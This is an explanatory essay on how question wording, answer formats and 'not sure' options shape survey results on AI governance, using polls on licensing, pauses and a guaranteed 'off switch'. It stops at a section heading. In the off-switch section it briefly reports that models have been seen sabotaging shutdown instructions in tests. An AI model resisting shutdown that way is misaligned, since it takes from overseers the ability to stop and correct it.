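# Surveying public opinion on AI safety and governance measures: question wording, its effects, and how to test for them

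## What a survey answer about AI policy can and cannot show

Public opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) use a sample of people to estimate what a whole population thinks of the technology and of possible government rules for it. They regularly find large majorities for regulation. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites many such results, including a global survey from October 2022 in which 71% of respondents disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed.

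Most of those respondents had probably never considered how such regulation would work. Some already held an opinion, while others formed one on the spot from the question's wording, and the percentage does not show how many did each. Survey researchers have worried about this problem since at least the 1940s, mostly in surveys on other topics.

### The measures, and who reads the polls

A governance mechanism is a specific arrangement for controlling AI. Pre-release testing means checking a new AI model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Licensing requires a company to get official permission before it builds or releases a powerful model. Liability makes a company pay for harm that its model causes. A pause stops work on more powerful models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A shutdown requirement obliges developers to keep a working way of switching a model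 off. Preemption means that a federal law bars the American states from making their own AI rules.

Legislators read polls on these measures to judge what voters will accept, and companies read them to judge how the public will receive their products and policies. Campaigners use them to show public support, and often pay for them. The American advocacy group AIPI (2026) polls on government testing of AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has published a survey on whether anyone should build it. A sponsor's interest in the result is a good reason to read the question before the percentage, though it doesn't make the poll wrong.

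### What researchers had asked by 2023

The best record of how researchers had asked about AI up to 2023 is AI SHARE (the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange), a database built by a laboratory at Purdue University with partners at other American universities. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) report in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that its first release contained 1,872 survey items from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The database team collected only English-language questions. Of the 189 studies that surveyed the general public, 174 came from academic publications, so the database contains few of the commercial and campaign polls that many headlines are based on.

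Of the questions, 88% concerned what people know or believe about AI, 7% concerned behaviour and 4% concerned feelings. The surveys usually targeted American adults as a whole, and many did not check whether respondents knew what AI was. Sampling was often weak. Among 112 studies, 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population, 39% made some such effort, and 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

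In April 2025 Dreksler, Clare and colleagues gave the same totals and wrote that an update was under way. Those totals leave out the polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, and all later polls. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a separate compilation, holds 1,785 questions from 50 countries, but few of them are comparable. It groups only three questions on concern about AI causing human extinction, from two organisations in one country.

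### What the margin of error covers

Sampling error, at least, can be calculated. If a pollster draws *n* people at random and about half of them say yes, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). *Public Perception of AI* (2024) draws on a survey of 1,000 adults in each of ten countries, so its margin is about 3 percentage points for each country and 1 point for all 10,000 people combined. The margin for the Future of Life Institute's 2,000 interviews is about 2.2 points.

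The margin of error describes how far a result might be off because the pollster happened to reach some people and not others. It assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel (a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys) is not. It also doesn't measure the effect of question wording. If a pollster asked two million people a loaded question, the margin of error would fall below a tenth of a percentage point, but the wording would still bias the answers.

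### From question to answer

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a question into four steps, which Effortmark's *Book review* of their work describes. A respondent who is asked whether the government should require safety tests on advanced AI before its release understands the question, retrieves relevant information from memory, forms a judgement, and fits that judgement to the options offered.

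To understand a survey question, respondents have to connect its key terms to things they know, and "advanced AI" may make them think of a chatbot, a film robot or very little. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that an earlier phase of the research found that the public had no good grasp of what AI is or how it works. To develop a definition that later respondents could use, the researchers ran a separate survey of 250 people, which began by asking them to define AI in their own words. The Future of Life Institute describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep".

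Retrieval is easier when memory holds an answer, as it may for the date of a last dental visit. On AI testing, people may have little to recall, perhaps a headline or a bad experience with a customer service bot, and the previous question can affect which of these comes to mind. They then have to form a judgement from what they recall, and may not try very hard. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, a review of this research, argues that the four-step account needs two supplements. One is satisficing, which means doing just enough mental work to produce an acceptable answer. The other treats the survey as a kind of conversation, in which people guess what the asker means.

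Respondents then have to fit their judgement to one of the answers offered. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked about the balance of AI's risks and benefits, 28% of adults saw more risks and 14% more benefits, but the largest group, 43%, judged them equal. Dreksler, Law and colleagues use the case to warn against quoting the 28% alone. Without the middle option, the same people would have produced a different result, because those 43% would have had to choose a side or skip the question.

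### Converse and the people with no opinion

A person can complete all four steps without difficulty even if they had no opinion on the matter before the interviewer asked. Their answer is then called a non-attitude. *Opinion-Attitude Methodology*, a 1946 appraisal of polling methods, raised the possibility that pollsters set out to measure something "nonexistent prior to the gauging process".

The classic evidence comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions covered matters such as school desegregation, foreign aid and federal housing. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

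Two findings counted against the explanation that people had changed their minds. The totals hardly moved, so the number of people switching to one side would have had to be almost the same as the number switching to the other. Answers from 1956 also predicted answers from 1960 just as well as answers from 1958 did. If opinions had been drifting, the older answers should have predicted less well.

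Converse instead proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and always give it, while everyone else answers at random. If *s* is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that total is 65%, the model implies that *s* is 30% and that the other 70% answer at random.

A third interview can test the model. If 30 of 100 people have fixed opinions and the other 70 guess at random, about 35 will switch sides between the first two interviews. All 35 are guessers, so only half of them should repeat their second answer in the third interview. The other 65 are the 30 people with fixed opinions and 35 guessers who happened to repeat themselves, so about 73% of them should give the same answer again. On the question of whether government or private business should handle housing and electric power, Converse found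 an almost perfect fit to the model, with less than 20% of the electorate holding real opinions. The other questions fitted somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had truly changed their minds.

Critics blamed the questions for the unstable answers. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review for a National Academy of Sciences panel, quotes the main objection from Christopher Achen, who reanalysed the same interviews: "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents." On this view, a person has a steady attitude, but a vague question measures it slightly differently each time. Converse argued that wording could not be the only cause, because people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions. He also estimated that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would hold their positions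 over two years, but as Smith points out, he had no repeated interviews with politicians to support this estimate.

Smith took a position between Converse and the critics. In Smith's view, people do fairly often hide a lack of opinion behind a definite answer, but there is a continuum from no attitude through a loose one to a firm one, rather than the sharp division Converse had drawn. That seems right, and it matters for AI because Converse also found, and the critics did not refute, that answers were less stable on subjects further from everyday life. Answers about job guarantees were among the most stable, and answers about foreign aid were much less so. If the pattern holds, people should have firmer opinions about AI and their own work than about who should license a model.

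### A law that did not exist

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested for non-attitudes more directly by asking about a law they had invented. Their question began, "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed," and respondents could agree or disagree. Smith reports that 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side. HuffPost's *Beware* gives a range of 20 to 40% across the team's questions on fictitious or unknown laws. In one experiment, Bishop's group added the option "haven't thought much about this issue", and the share giving an opinion on the Act fell from 24% to 4%.

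Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

The invented opinions were not random, however. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have known them, and between 26 and 31% offered a view. One was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. On Smith's reading, many respondents favoured controlling inflation, assumed the Act was meant to do that, and so supported it. Someone who has never heard of a bill with "AI safety" in its name could reason the same way.

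Politicians' names are even stronger clues. In 1995 the *Washington Post* asked about the Public Affairs Act again, this time telling respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal it. According to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*, 43% now had an opinion, and they divided by party. HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the exercise online in 2013 with an "unsure" option. When the question mentioned only "some people", 15% took a side. When it attributed the call for repeal to President Obama, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When it attributed the call to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Most of the sample said they had no idea what the Act was about.

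### Answers from the top of the head

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers an explanation for both the unsteady answers and the power of clues. According to the paper, most people do not have opinions as specific as survey questions, but they do have conflicting ideas about most political issues, and they answer from whichever ideas come to mind at that moment. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, a book published the same year, Zaller called these ideas considerations and treated the answer as their average.

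In 2023 surveys compiled by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 60% of British respondents thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. Many people must hold both views, and either could come to mind first when they answer a survey question.

An imaginary respondent, Dana, is asked whether companies should need a licence to build the most powerful AI models. Dana has two reasons to support licensing (a model might help somebody make a bioweapon, and companies shouldn't check their own work) and two reasons to oppose it (a cousin's job depends on a new data centre, and government offices are slow). Each reason for licensing scores +1, each reason against scores −1, and only three of the four come to mind in any one interview. Of the four possible sets of three, two have a positive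 average and lead Dana to support licensing, while the other two have a negative average and lead Dana to oppose it. Over many interviews, Dana's answers would look exactly like those of one of Converse's coin-tossers, even though Dana has thought about the matter.

If the previous question is about bioweapons, that consideration is certain to be among the three. That leaves three possible combinations, two of them positive, so Dana's chance of supporting licensing rises from one half to two thirds. If the previous question is about jobs, the cousin is certain to come to mind and the chance falls to one third. Dana knows and believes the same things in both versions.

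In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) varied how questions framed an issue and found that support shifted in two of the four policy areas tested. Zaller accepted in a later essay that some attitudes are harder to shape and that the 1992 book had overlooked them. Researchers therefore can't assume that answers to a given AI question will change with its wording, and need to test the question in more than one form.

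### When errors cancel

In *The Rational Public* (1992), a study of about half a century of American polls, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion can be stable and respond sensibly to events even though few people are well informed. They accepted that individuals' answers are noisy, but argued that if the noise is random, errors in one direction offset errors in the other when the answers are combined.

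A poll's total can be stable even when most respondents are guessing. Suppose that 300 people in a sample of 1,000 have real opinions, 200 for a measure and 100 against, and the other 700 answer as if by tossing a coin. About 550 will say yes. If they are all asked again, some 350 of the guessers will change sides, but the total will rarely land more than three points from 55%. Support among those with an opinion was 67%, so the guessers have moved the total closer to 50%. The poll understates the majority but still shows correctly which side has it.

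People who guess between agreeing and disagreeing should split about evenly, so guessing alone cannot produce a very large majority. In June 2018 Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 82% agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management. Only 6% disagreed, so if guessers split evenly, there can't have been many more than 12% of them. Either nearly everyone does want AI managed carefully, or something made the guessers more likely to agree.

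Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to a statement about AI, about robots or about both. The differences in agreement were indistinguishable from zero, which let them exclude the choice of term as a source of bias. But every version asked for agreement with a statement, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, would have raised agreement with all of them alike. The statement was also easy to agree with, since few people are likely to want the technology managed carelessly. The 82% agreement is probably solid evidence that people reject leaving AI alone, but it can't be read as support for licensing or a pause, because the statement mentioned neither.

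Page and Shapiro's defence fails when the errors mostly push answers in the same direction. A question that brings jobs to mind may push Dana against licensing, but it will push someone who expects to lose a job to AI the other way, and across a population the two effects may roughly offset each other. Naming a party leader drives the two parties' supporters apart, so total support can barely change even though the survey's design has created the partisan split. The effects of mentioning bioweapons are unlikely to cancel out, because hardly anyone sees bioweapons as a reason for looser rules. If everyone were like Dana, that reminder would raise support from 50% to 67%, and a bigger sample would only measure the 67% more precisely.

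In June 2026, for example, AIPI asked Americans about federal testing of the most advanced models before release, and explained that the tests would check whether the models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". Every respondent was therefore given the most serious reasons for testing before answering. The wording is a reasonable description of tests for national security risks. Leaving out the weapons would not have made the question neutral, because respondents would have had to guess what the government was testing for.

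## Turning a governance mechanism into a question

A survey designer must decide how much of a policy to put into a question before choosing the wording. The most general questions are about a goal, such as careful management of AI. A question about a principle states a rule, such as that humans must be able to shut down a powerful model, but leaves out who would enforce it. A question about a mechanism specifies who must do what, such as a federal agency that tests each new model and may block its release. Support tends to fall as questions include more of the policy, although the size of the drop varies a lot and added detail sometimes raises support.

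### From "carefully managed" to "regulated by the government"

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) asked 3,524 American adults in May 2021 whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government". They made these separate questions because earlier surveys had found strong support for careful management but disagreement over whether researchers, companies, non-profit groups or the government should do it. Respondents favoured both, but according to Dreksler and colleagues, support for government regulation was far lower.

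O'Shaughnessy and colleagues put the same questions to 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom worked in technology. The students supported careful management more strongly than the public did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The difference on government regulation was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If the two questions had measured the same attitude, the students should have shown stronger support than the public on both. Because it named the government, the regulation question also measured something else, probably what people think of government.

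A vague question also lets respondents imagine the version of a policy they like best. Suppose 90 people in 100 want AI managed carefully, but 40 of them want a government agency to do it, 30 want an independent body and 20 want the companies. The goal gets 90% support, but no manager is the first choice of more than 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind between the two questions.

However, people often accept options besides their first choice. In the October 2022 global survey, 70% agreed with regulation shared between industry, government and existing regulators, 67% with a dedicated independent regulator, and 64% with regulation by the industry that develops or uses AI. These figures add up to about 200%, so if everyone answered all three items, at least half must have agreed with more than one. Asking about a mechanism on its own therefore shows whether people would accept it,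 not whether they would choose it over the alternatives.

Legal compulsion sometimes appears to reduce support only slightly. Dreksler and colleagues cite a July 2023 American poll in which 77% supported AI companies committing to security tests before release, and 71% agreed that Congress should turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

A 2020 survey of Americans by Morgan and colleagues, also cited by Dreksler and colleagues, found a much larger difference. In it, 72% agreed that the US military could ethically use missiles that search for and destroy targets autonomously if a human had to authorise the strike, but only 17% agreed if no human had to. Part of this gap comes from the wording. The first statement said the missiles should be allowed *only* with human authorisation, so anyone who wanted firm human control would agree with it and disagree with the second. The two figures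 are better read as two measurements of one opinion than as a 55-point drop in support.

In the same survey, a different detail, that the enemy was using autonomous weapons, raised support for using them. When American forces were facing defeat, 40% accepted the weapons if the enemy was not using them, and 67% if it was. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues likewise suggest that lukewarm support for regulating AI in general may hide stronger support for regulating particular uses. For most of the uses they asked about, a little under 50% of people supported government regulation and many were neutral, but a majority wanted it for autonomous weapons.

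A question full of technical detail may collect more non-attitudes than a vague one, because few people have a view on how an agency should test a model. The most useful details to add are ones respondents can judge from ordinary experience, such as who holds a power, who pays for it and what stops working when someone uses it.

### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Even when a question specifies a mechanism well, it must also say what the mechanism applies to, because respondents differ in what they take "AI" to be. Two 2025 polls that described AI differently got seemingly contradictory results from Americans. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. For its *AI Monitor 2025*, the polling firm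 Ipsos (2025) asked about products and services that use AI. Second Raven's newsletter article about the two polls, *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, reports that 42% of Americans in the Ipsos poll thought these had more benefits than drawbacks and 41% thought the reverse.

The results are less contradictory than they look, because someone can find AI products useful on balance and still worry about how far the technology is spreading. The question formats also differed. Pew offered a middle answer, while Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement, so acquiescence would push its results towards the benefits. Pew's result is unlikely to reflect random instability, because when the Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question in June 2026, 52% of respondents were concerned and 9% were excited, almost the same as a year before.

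Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults in October 2025 and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. The larger divide was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses. In the first group, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among those who had considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed.

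The interviews can't establish Second Raven's conclusion that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. Nobody randomly assigned respondents to think about themselves or about society, and people who already dislike AI may be the ones who bring up job losses when an interviewer asks for their reasons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about both kinds of benefit directly in 2021 and found that 45.2% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally and 44.8% expected it to benefit society. Opinion may have changed since then, but those figures don't suggest that the word "society" alone turns people against AI. Second Raven also got 50% agreement and 20% disagreement from the same statement that had split Ipsos's American respondents almost evenly, so differences in the sample or the answer options must matter too.

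A third poll fits Second Raven's account better. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 American adults about the benefits and drawbacks of AI "for society". 25% thought the benefits were greater, 36% thought the drawbacks were, 20% called them equal and 19% were unsure. Like Ipsos's question, this one asked about benefits, but the answers leaned towards drawbacks, as one would expect if mentioning society brings its problems to mind. YouGov also offered a balanced set of answers, so the result can't be attributed to the mention of society alone.

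In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that asking about "AI", "robots" or both made no detectable difference to support for careful management. In another experiment in the same survey, they randomly gave people the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten applications used it. An appendix published by the Centre for the Governance of AI shows that the term significantly changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. People pictured different things but could still agree that all of them needed careful management. The same respondents were less willing to support developing "high-level machine intelligence" than developing AI, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. A term that signals a more powerful technology can therefore shift opinion even where switching between everyday terms does not.

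What people mean by "AI" also changes over time. The definition that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues showed respondents in 2021 gave examples such as spam filters, photo recognition and factory work, but didn't mention chatbots. On Pew's question, the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, while ChatGPT was becoming widely known. Some of that rise may reflect new worries about the same technology and some may come from people thinking of a new technology, but Pew's question can't separate the two. In a survey on rules for the most powerful models, describing those models is safer than relying on the term "AI".

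### Several ideas in one question

Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled when it contains two or more ideas but allows only one answer. One statement in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey (*AI Toplines*, 2026) combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it, and 84% of respondents agreed. Respondents can't answer such a statement accurately if they think the risk is small but worth a hearing in Congress, or if they think it is serious but wouldn't trust Congress with it.

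Longer bundles are even harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) polled 1,004 likely voters that February on the statement that AI systems must not be designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and 76% agreed. If people agreed only when they accepted all four parts, and their views on each part were independent, each part would need about 93% support (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75). If the same people accepted or rejected all four together, each part would have 76% support. If many respondents reacted only to the weapons, the result would contain almost no information about views on AI that improves itself.

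Other results from the same poll suggest that people do respond to the gist of a combined statement. The Future of Life Institute had them choose between pairs of statements on human control, concentrated power, human relationships, freedom and accountability. Between 69% and 77% chose the more restrictive side of each pair. A sixth pair combined all five themes, and 80% chose the restrictive side. If people had chosen the combined statement only when they agreed with every part, it should have got no more than 69%, the share for the least popular of the five. The opposing statement also combined several claims, so respondents probably picked the side that sounded closer to their general outlook.

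Unfamiliar terms cause a different problem, because people may answer without understanding the question. When asked about the Future of Life Institute's statement that development of "superintelligence" should be prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, 24% of respondents chose "not sure". Between 13% and 18% did so on four other statements about human control. The term "superintelligence", which the statement did not define, may have caused some of that uncertainty, but so may the prohibition or its two conditions.

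Explaining a term can introduce an argument. Before asking about lethal autonomous weapons, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues told people that such weapons might improve national security and put fewer service members in danger, and then mentioned the risk of an arms race. They found less opposition than other surveys had, and Dreksler and colleagues suggest that opening with a popular benefit may partly explain this. Describing what a system does, without saying whether that is good, leaves more of the judgement to the respondent.

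### Forbidding, not allowing and pausing

The verb in a question can affect the answers as much as the noun. In 1940 the American pollster Elmo Roper asked one sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a comparable sample whether it should allow them. Donald Rugg published the results the next year in *Experiments in Wording Questions*. Forbidding the speeches and not allowing them are logically the same policy, but among respondents with an opinion, 54% would forbid them and 75% would not allow them, a difference of 21 percentage points.

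Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches by then, but there was still a large gap between the share who would "forbid" them and the share who would "not allow" them. The effect was weaker on some other subjects, so a designer can't correct every question containing "forbid" by a fixed amount.

In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz attributed the difference to people without a strong view, who consider the act that the verb describes. Forbidding sounds harsh and allowing sounds like approval, so they say no to both. On this account, Roper's figures divide into 54% who wanted the speeches stopped, 25% who were willing to allow them, and 21% who would do neither. That 21% counted as tolerant when the question used "forbid" and intolerant when it used "allow".

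If the same thing happens with AI, "Should the government allow companies to release models that fail a safety test?" would produce a larger majority for control than "Should the government forbid it?" Reports can obscure which verb respondents saw. The AI Policy Institute's report on its June survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), labels the same answer about local data centres "Do not allow" in one chart and "Ban data centers" in another. Readers have to check the toplines for the original wording.

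The words "ban" and "pause" also leave unclear how long a measure would last. The option that AIPI headed "Ban" would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than what already exists, until research had proved it safe. Many people would call that a pause. But a pause with no stated end or condition could last as long as a ban. Respondents can tell from the label how severe the measure is meant to sound, but what they would be accepting depends on how long it lasts and what would end it.

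It also matters whether the verb calls for a law. AIPI found 82% agreement that companies "should not build" AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, while 69% agreed with the Future of Life Institute's statement that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited" until its two conditions are met. A person can think a company is wrong to build something without wanting the government to outlaw it. But the Future of Life Institute also set a higher bar for lifting the prohibition and used different answer options, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the effect of "prohibited". Measuring that effect would require two versions of a question that differ only in that wording.

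### Rewriting the off switch

The most popular item in AIPI's section on human control read: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

This is good evidence of support for a principle. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had used very different wording, asking whether powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators promptly shut them down, and 83% agreed. When it included a "dependable off-switch" in a longer statement about human control and asked people to choose between that statement and a case for more independent AI, 77% chose the one with the switch. Support varied a little, but opposition was small each time.

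The off-switch item is poor evidence for any particular policy. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) acknowledges that the item "did not specify a mechanism". "There should be" names no actor, so one respondent could imagine an engineer at the company and another a federal official. "Off switch" suggests a household appliance that someone can turn off with little consequence and turn on again later. "Guaranteed" describes something nobody yet knows how to deliver. AIPI itself points out that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem and have seen models sabotage shutdown instructions in tests. AIPI also writes that voters think the most powerful systems should be built "only if they can be shut down". The item doesn't support that claim, because a respondent can want an off switch without opposing every system that lacks one.

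A designer who wanted to know what policy people would accept could break the item into several questions, starting with who controls the switch:

> Suppose one of the most powerful AI models starts causing serious harm that nobody intended. Who should have the power to switch it off? *Only the company that runs it; only a government agency; either of them acting alone; only both acting together; nobody; not sure.*

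This version would measure who people want to have the authority. The 86% could easily disagree about that. In the October 2022 global survey, 49% of Americans lacked confidence in their government to govern AI in the public's interest, and confidence in technology companies was only slightly higher. If 40% wanted the company to decide alone and 40% wanted an agency to decide, no arrangement for using the switch would have a majority, even though nearly everyone would favour having one.

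The next set of questions would concern what the switch turns off. AIPI distinguishes control over the specialised chips that AI needs, control over access to a model, and control over the power, network and buildings of a data centre. Few respondents will know these terms, so each version should describe what would happen:

> Would you support or oppose a law under which...
>
> - a company must be able to cut off everyone's access to one AI model, while its other models keep running?
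> - the operator of a data centre must be able to cut its power or network connection, which would also stop other services running there?
> - companies need a licence to use the specialised chips that run the most powerful AI, and the government can withdraw that licence?

Each version measures acceptance of a different intervention. Cutting access to one model is probably closest to what most people imagine when they hear "off switch". The data centre version adds harm to bystanders, so lower support could mean that people object to the side effects but still support an off switch. Withdrawing a licence to use chips might take weeks and would not by itself stop a model that is already running, so support for that version would be support for licensing. Citing the 86% as evidence of support for withdrawing licences would stretch the result a long way.

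AIPI's item also left out the price of using a switch, which a third question could vary:

> Suppose officials sometimes used the off switch by mistake, and hospitals and businesses lost the use of the model for [*an hour / a day / a week*]. Would you support or oppose requiring an off switch?

Each respondent would see one duration, chosen at random. Comparing the three groups would show how much disruption people are willing to risk. If support were 80% for an hour and 45% for a week, a legislator would know that majority support depended on mistaken shutdowns being short. If support stayed at 80% for all three durations, people might value the switch highly or might not have noticed the duration, and the designer would need another check to tell which. The durations should come from someone who knows what an actual shutdown would involve, because invented disruption can create opposition,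 just as an alarming example can create support.

All these versions let people approve of shutdown requirements without giving anything up. The last question would make them choose:

> If the government could introduce only one of these rules for the most powerful AI models, which would you prefer? *Companies must show that they can shut a model down before they release it; government experts must test a model for dangerous abilities before its release; neither; not sure.*

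This would measure people's priorities, and the result would depend on which alternative they were offered. A shutdown requirement would probably win easily against leaving everything to the companies, but it might well lose to government testing, even among people who had just agreed that there should be an off switch, since many of them may prefer to catch a dangerous model before anyone needs to turn it off.

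## Choosing the answer options and the alternatives

The answer format limits what respondents can say about a policy. They may have to agree or disagree with a statement, support or oppose a measure, or choose between two policies, with or without a neutral or unsure option. Survey researchers have compared these formats for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI, and changing the format alone can move a result by 10 percentage points or more.

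### Agreeing with a statement

Agree/disagree questions are easy to write, but acquiescence affects them more than it affects other formats. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser read one sample of Americans the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 60% agreed. They read a comparable sample the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed. When they asked another sample to choose between the two causes, 54% picked social conditions and 46% picked individuals.

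In their 2010 review *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser estimate that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, usually has an effect of about 10 percentage points. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. If nobody acquiesced, the two figures would match. Satisficing may explain part of the difference, because people tend to look first for reasons to accept a claim, and those who want to finish quickly stop before looking for reasons to reject it.

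In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used agree/disagree statements for human control of AI and support/oppose questions for eight specific policies. Agreement with the three statements, one of them about the off switch, ranged from 82% to 86%, while support for the policies ranged from 55% to 71%. Acquiescence probably explains some of the gap, but AIPI also included a critics' argument with every policy question and no objections with the statements.

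Reversing a statement for half the sample would help separate the two explanations. AIPI found that 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Suppose only 60% of a second group disagreed with the reversed statement, that companies should be free to build such AI before demonstrating control. The average, 71%, would then be a better estimate of support than either figure.

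### Support, oppose or stay in the middle

Asking whether people support or oppose a measure gives them no statement to agree with, but some may want neither answer. Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle option usually raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 points and hardly changed the balance between the other answers. Adding a middle option can therefore bring a majority for one side below 50% while leaving that side ahead.

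YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023) offered 2,000 American adults both a middle option and "not sure". It found that 58% wanted AI to be much or somewhat more regulated, 10% wanted less regulation, 16% wanted no change and 16% were not sure. If YouGov had offered only "more" and "less", and the other 32% had split in the same proportions as everyone else, 85% would have chosen "more".

The number of steps on a scale also affects how many people choose the middle. When the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) asked in January 2023 whether AI would do more good than harm to society, more harm than good, or about equal amounts, 9% said more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. In April, Elsey and Moss (2023) offered finer gradations of good and harm in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They found that 48% expected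 more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance.

Finer steps let people with a slight leaning express it, which probably shrank the middle group. But they can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 27 points lost from the middle had moved to "more good", that answer would have reached only 36%, not 48%. Monmouth had also described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", and Elsey and Moss suspect this made people imagine something more frightening.

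### Whether to offer "not sure"

Only 11% of the items in the AI SHARE database offered "don't know" as an answer. On the other items, people without an opinion had to say so unprompted, skip the question or choose one of the answers offered.

In 1974 Schuman and Presser tested the effect of offering a "no opinion" option by asking Americans whether the Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. In the standard version, 50% agreed, 35% disagreed and 15% volunteered that they didn't know. In the other version, interviewers first said that not everyone has an opinion on such things and that people without one could say so. The share without an opinion rose to 38%, while 39% agreed and 23% disagreed. Almost a quarter of the public would take a side or not depending on whether the interviewer offered the option.

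The traditional explanation is that those people had non-attitudes, meaning no real opinion on the issue, and that the option removes them from the results. George Bishop's experiment with the invented Public Affairs Act supports this view, because hardly anyone gave an opinion on the Act when offered an easy way to say they had none.

Krosnick argued that a "no opinion" option also lets people avoid the work of stating opinions they do have. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested both views with nine experiments in three household surveys. People with little education chose the option most often, which fits either view, since they may know less about an issue or find the questions more tiring. But people who were making little effort also tended to choose it, and respondents chose it more often later in the survey.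 That last finding points to satisficing (giving an easy answer to save effort), since people don't lose their opinions during an interview.

If offering "no opinion" mainly removed people who were guessing, the remaining answers should have been more consistent over time than answers to the same question without the option. Krosnick and colleagues checked this and found that they were no more consistent.

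*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) notes that Krosnick's data came from telephone and face-to-face interviews around 1990, and argues that researchers should reassess what has become conventional wisdom. *Scale-sensitive response behavior* reports that later studies still disagree about whether a "don't know" option affects data quality. It adds that people also choose "don't know" for reasons other than ignorance or laziness. Some are torn and have no middle option, while others don't understand the question or the points on the scale.

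The evidence is easier to reconcile if the effect of offering "not sure" depends on the subject. The option may lead some people to withhold real opinions on a familiar issue, but they have none to withhold about an invented law. For most people, a licence for AI chips is probably closer to the invented law, and the effect of AI on their job is closer to the familiar issue. Questions about governance mechanisms should therefore usually include "not sure", and the pollster should publish how many people chose it.

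AIPI did both. The share of respondents who were not sure ranged from 9% on the off switch question to 22% on a choice about local data centres. It averaged 14% over the first six policy questions and 18% over the last seven, which could mean that people were getting tired or that the later questions were harder.

### The order of the options

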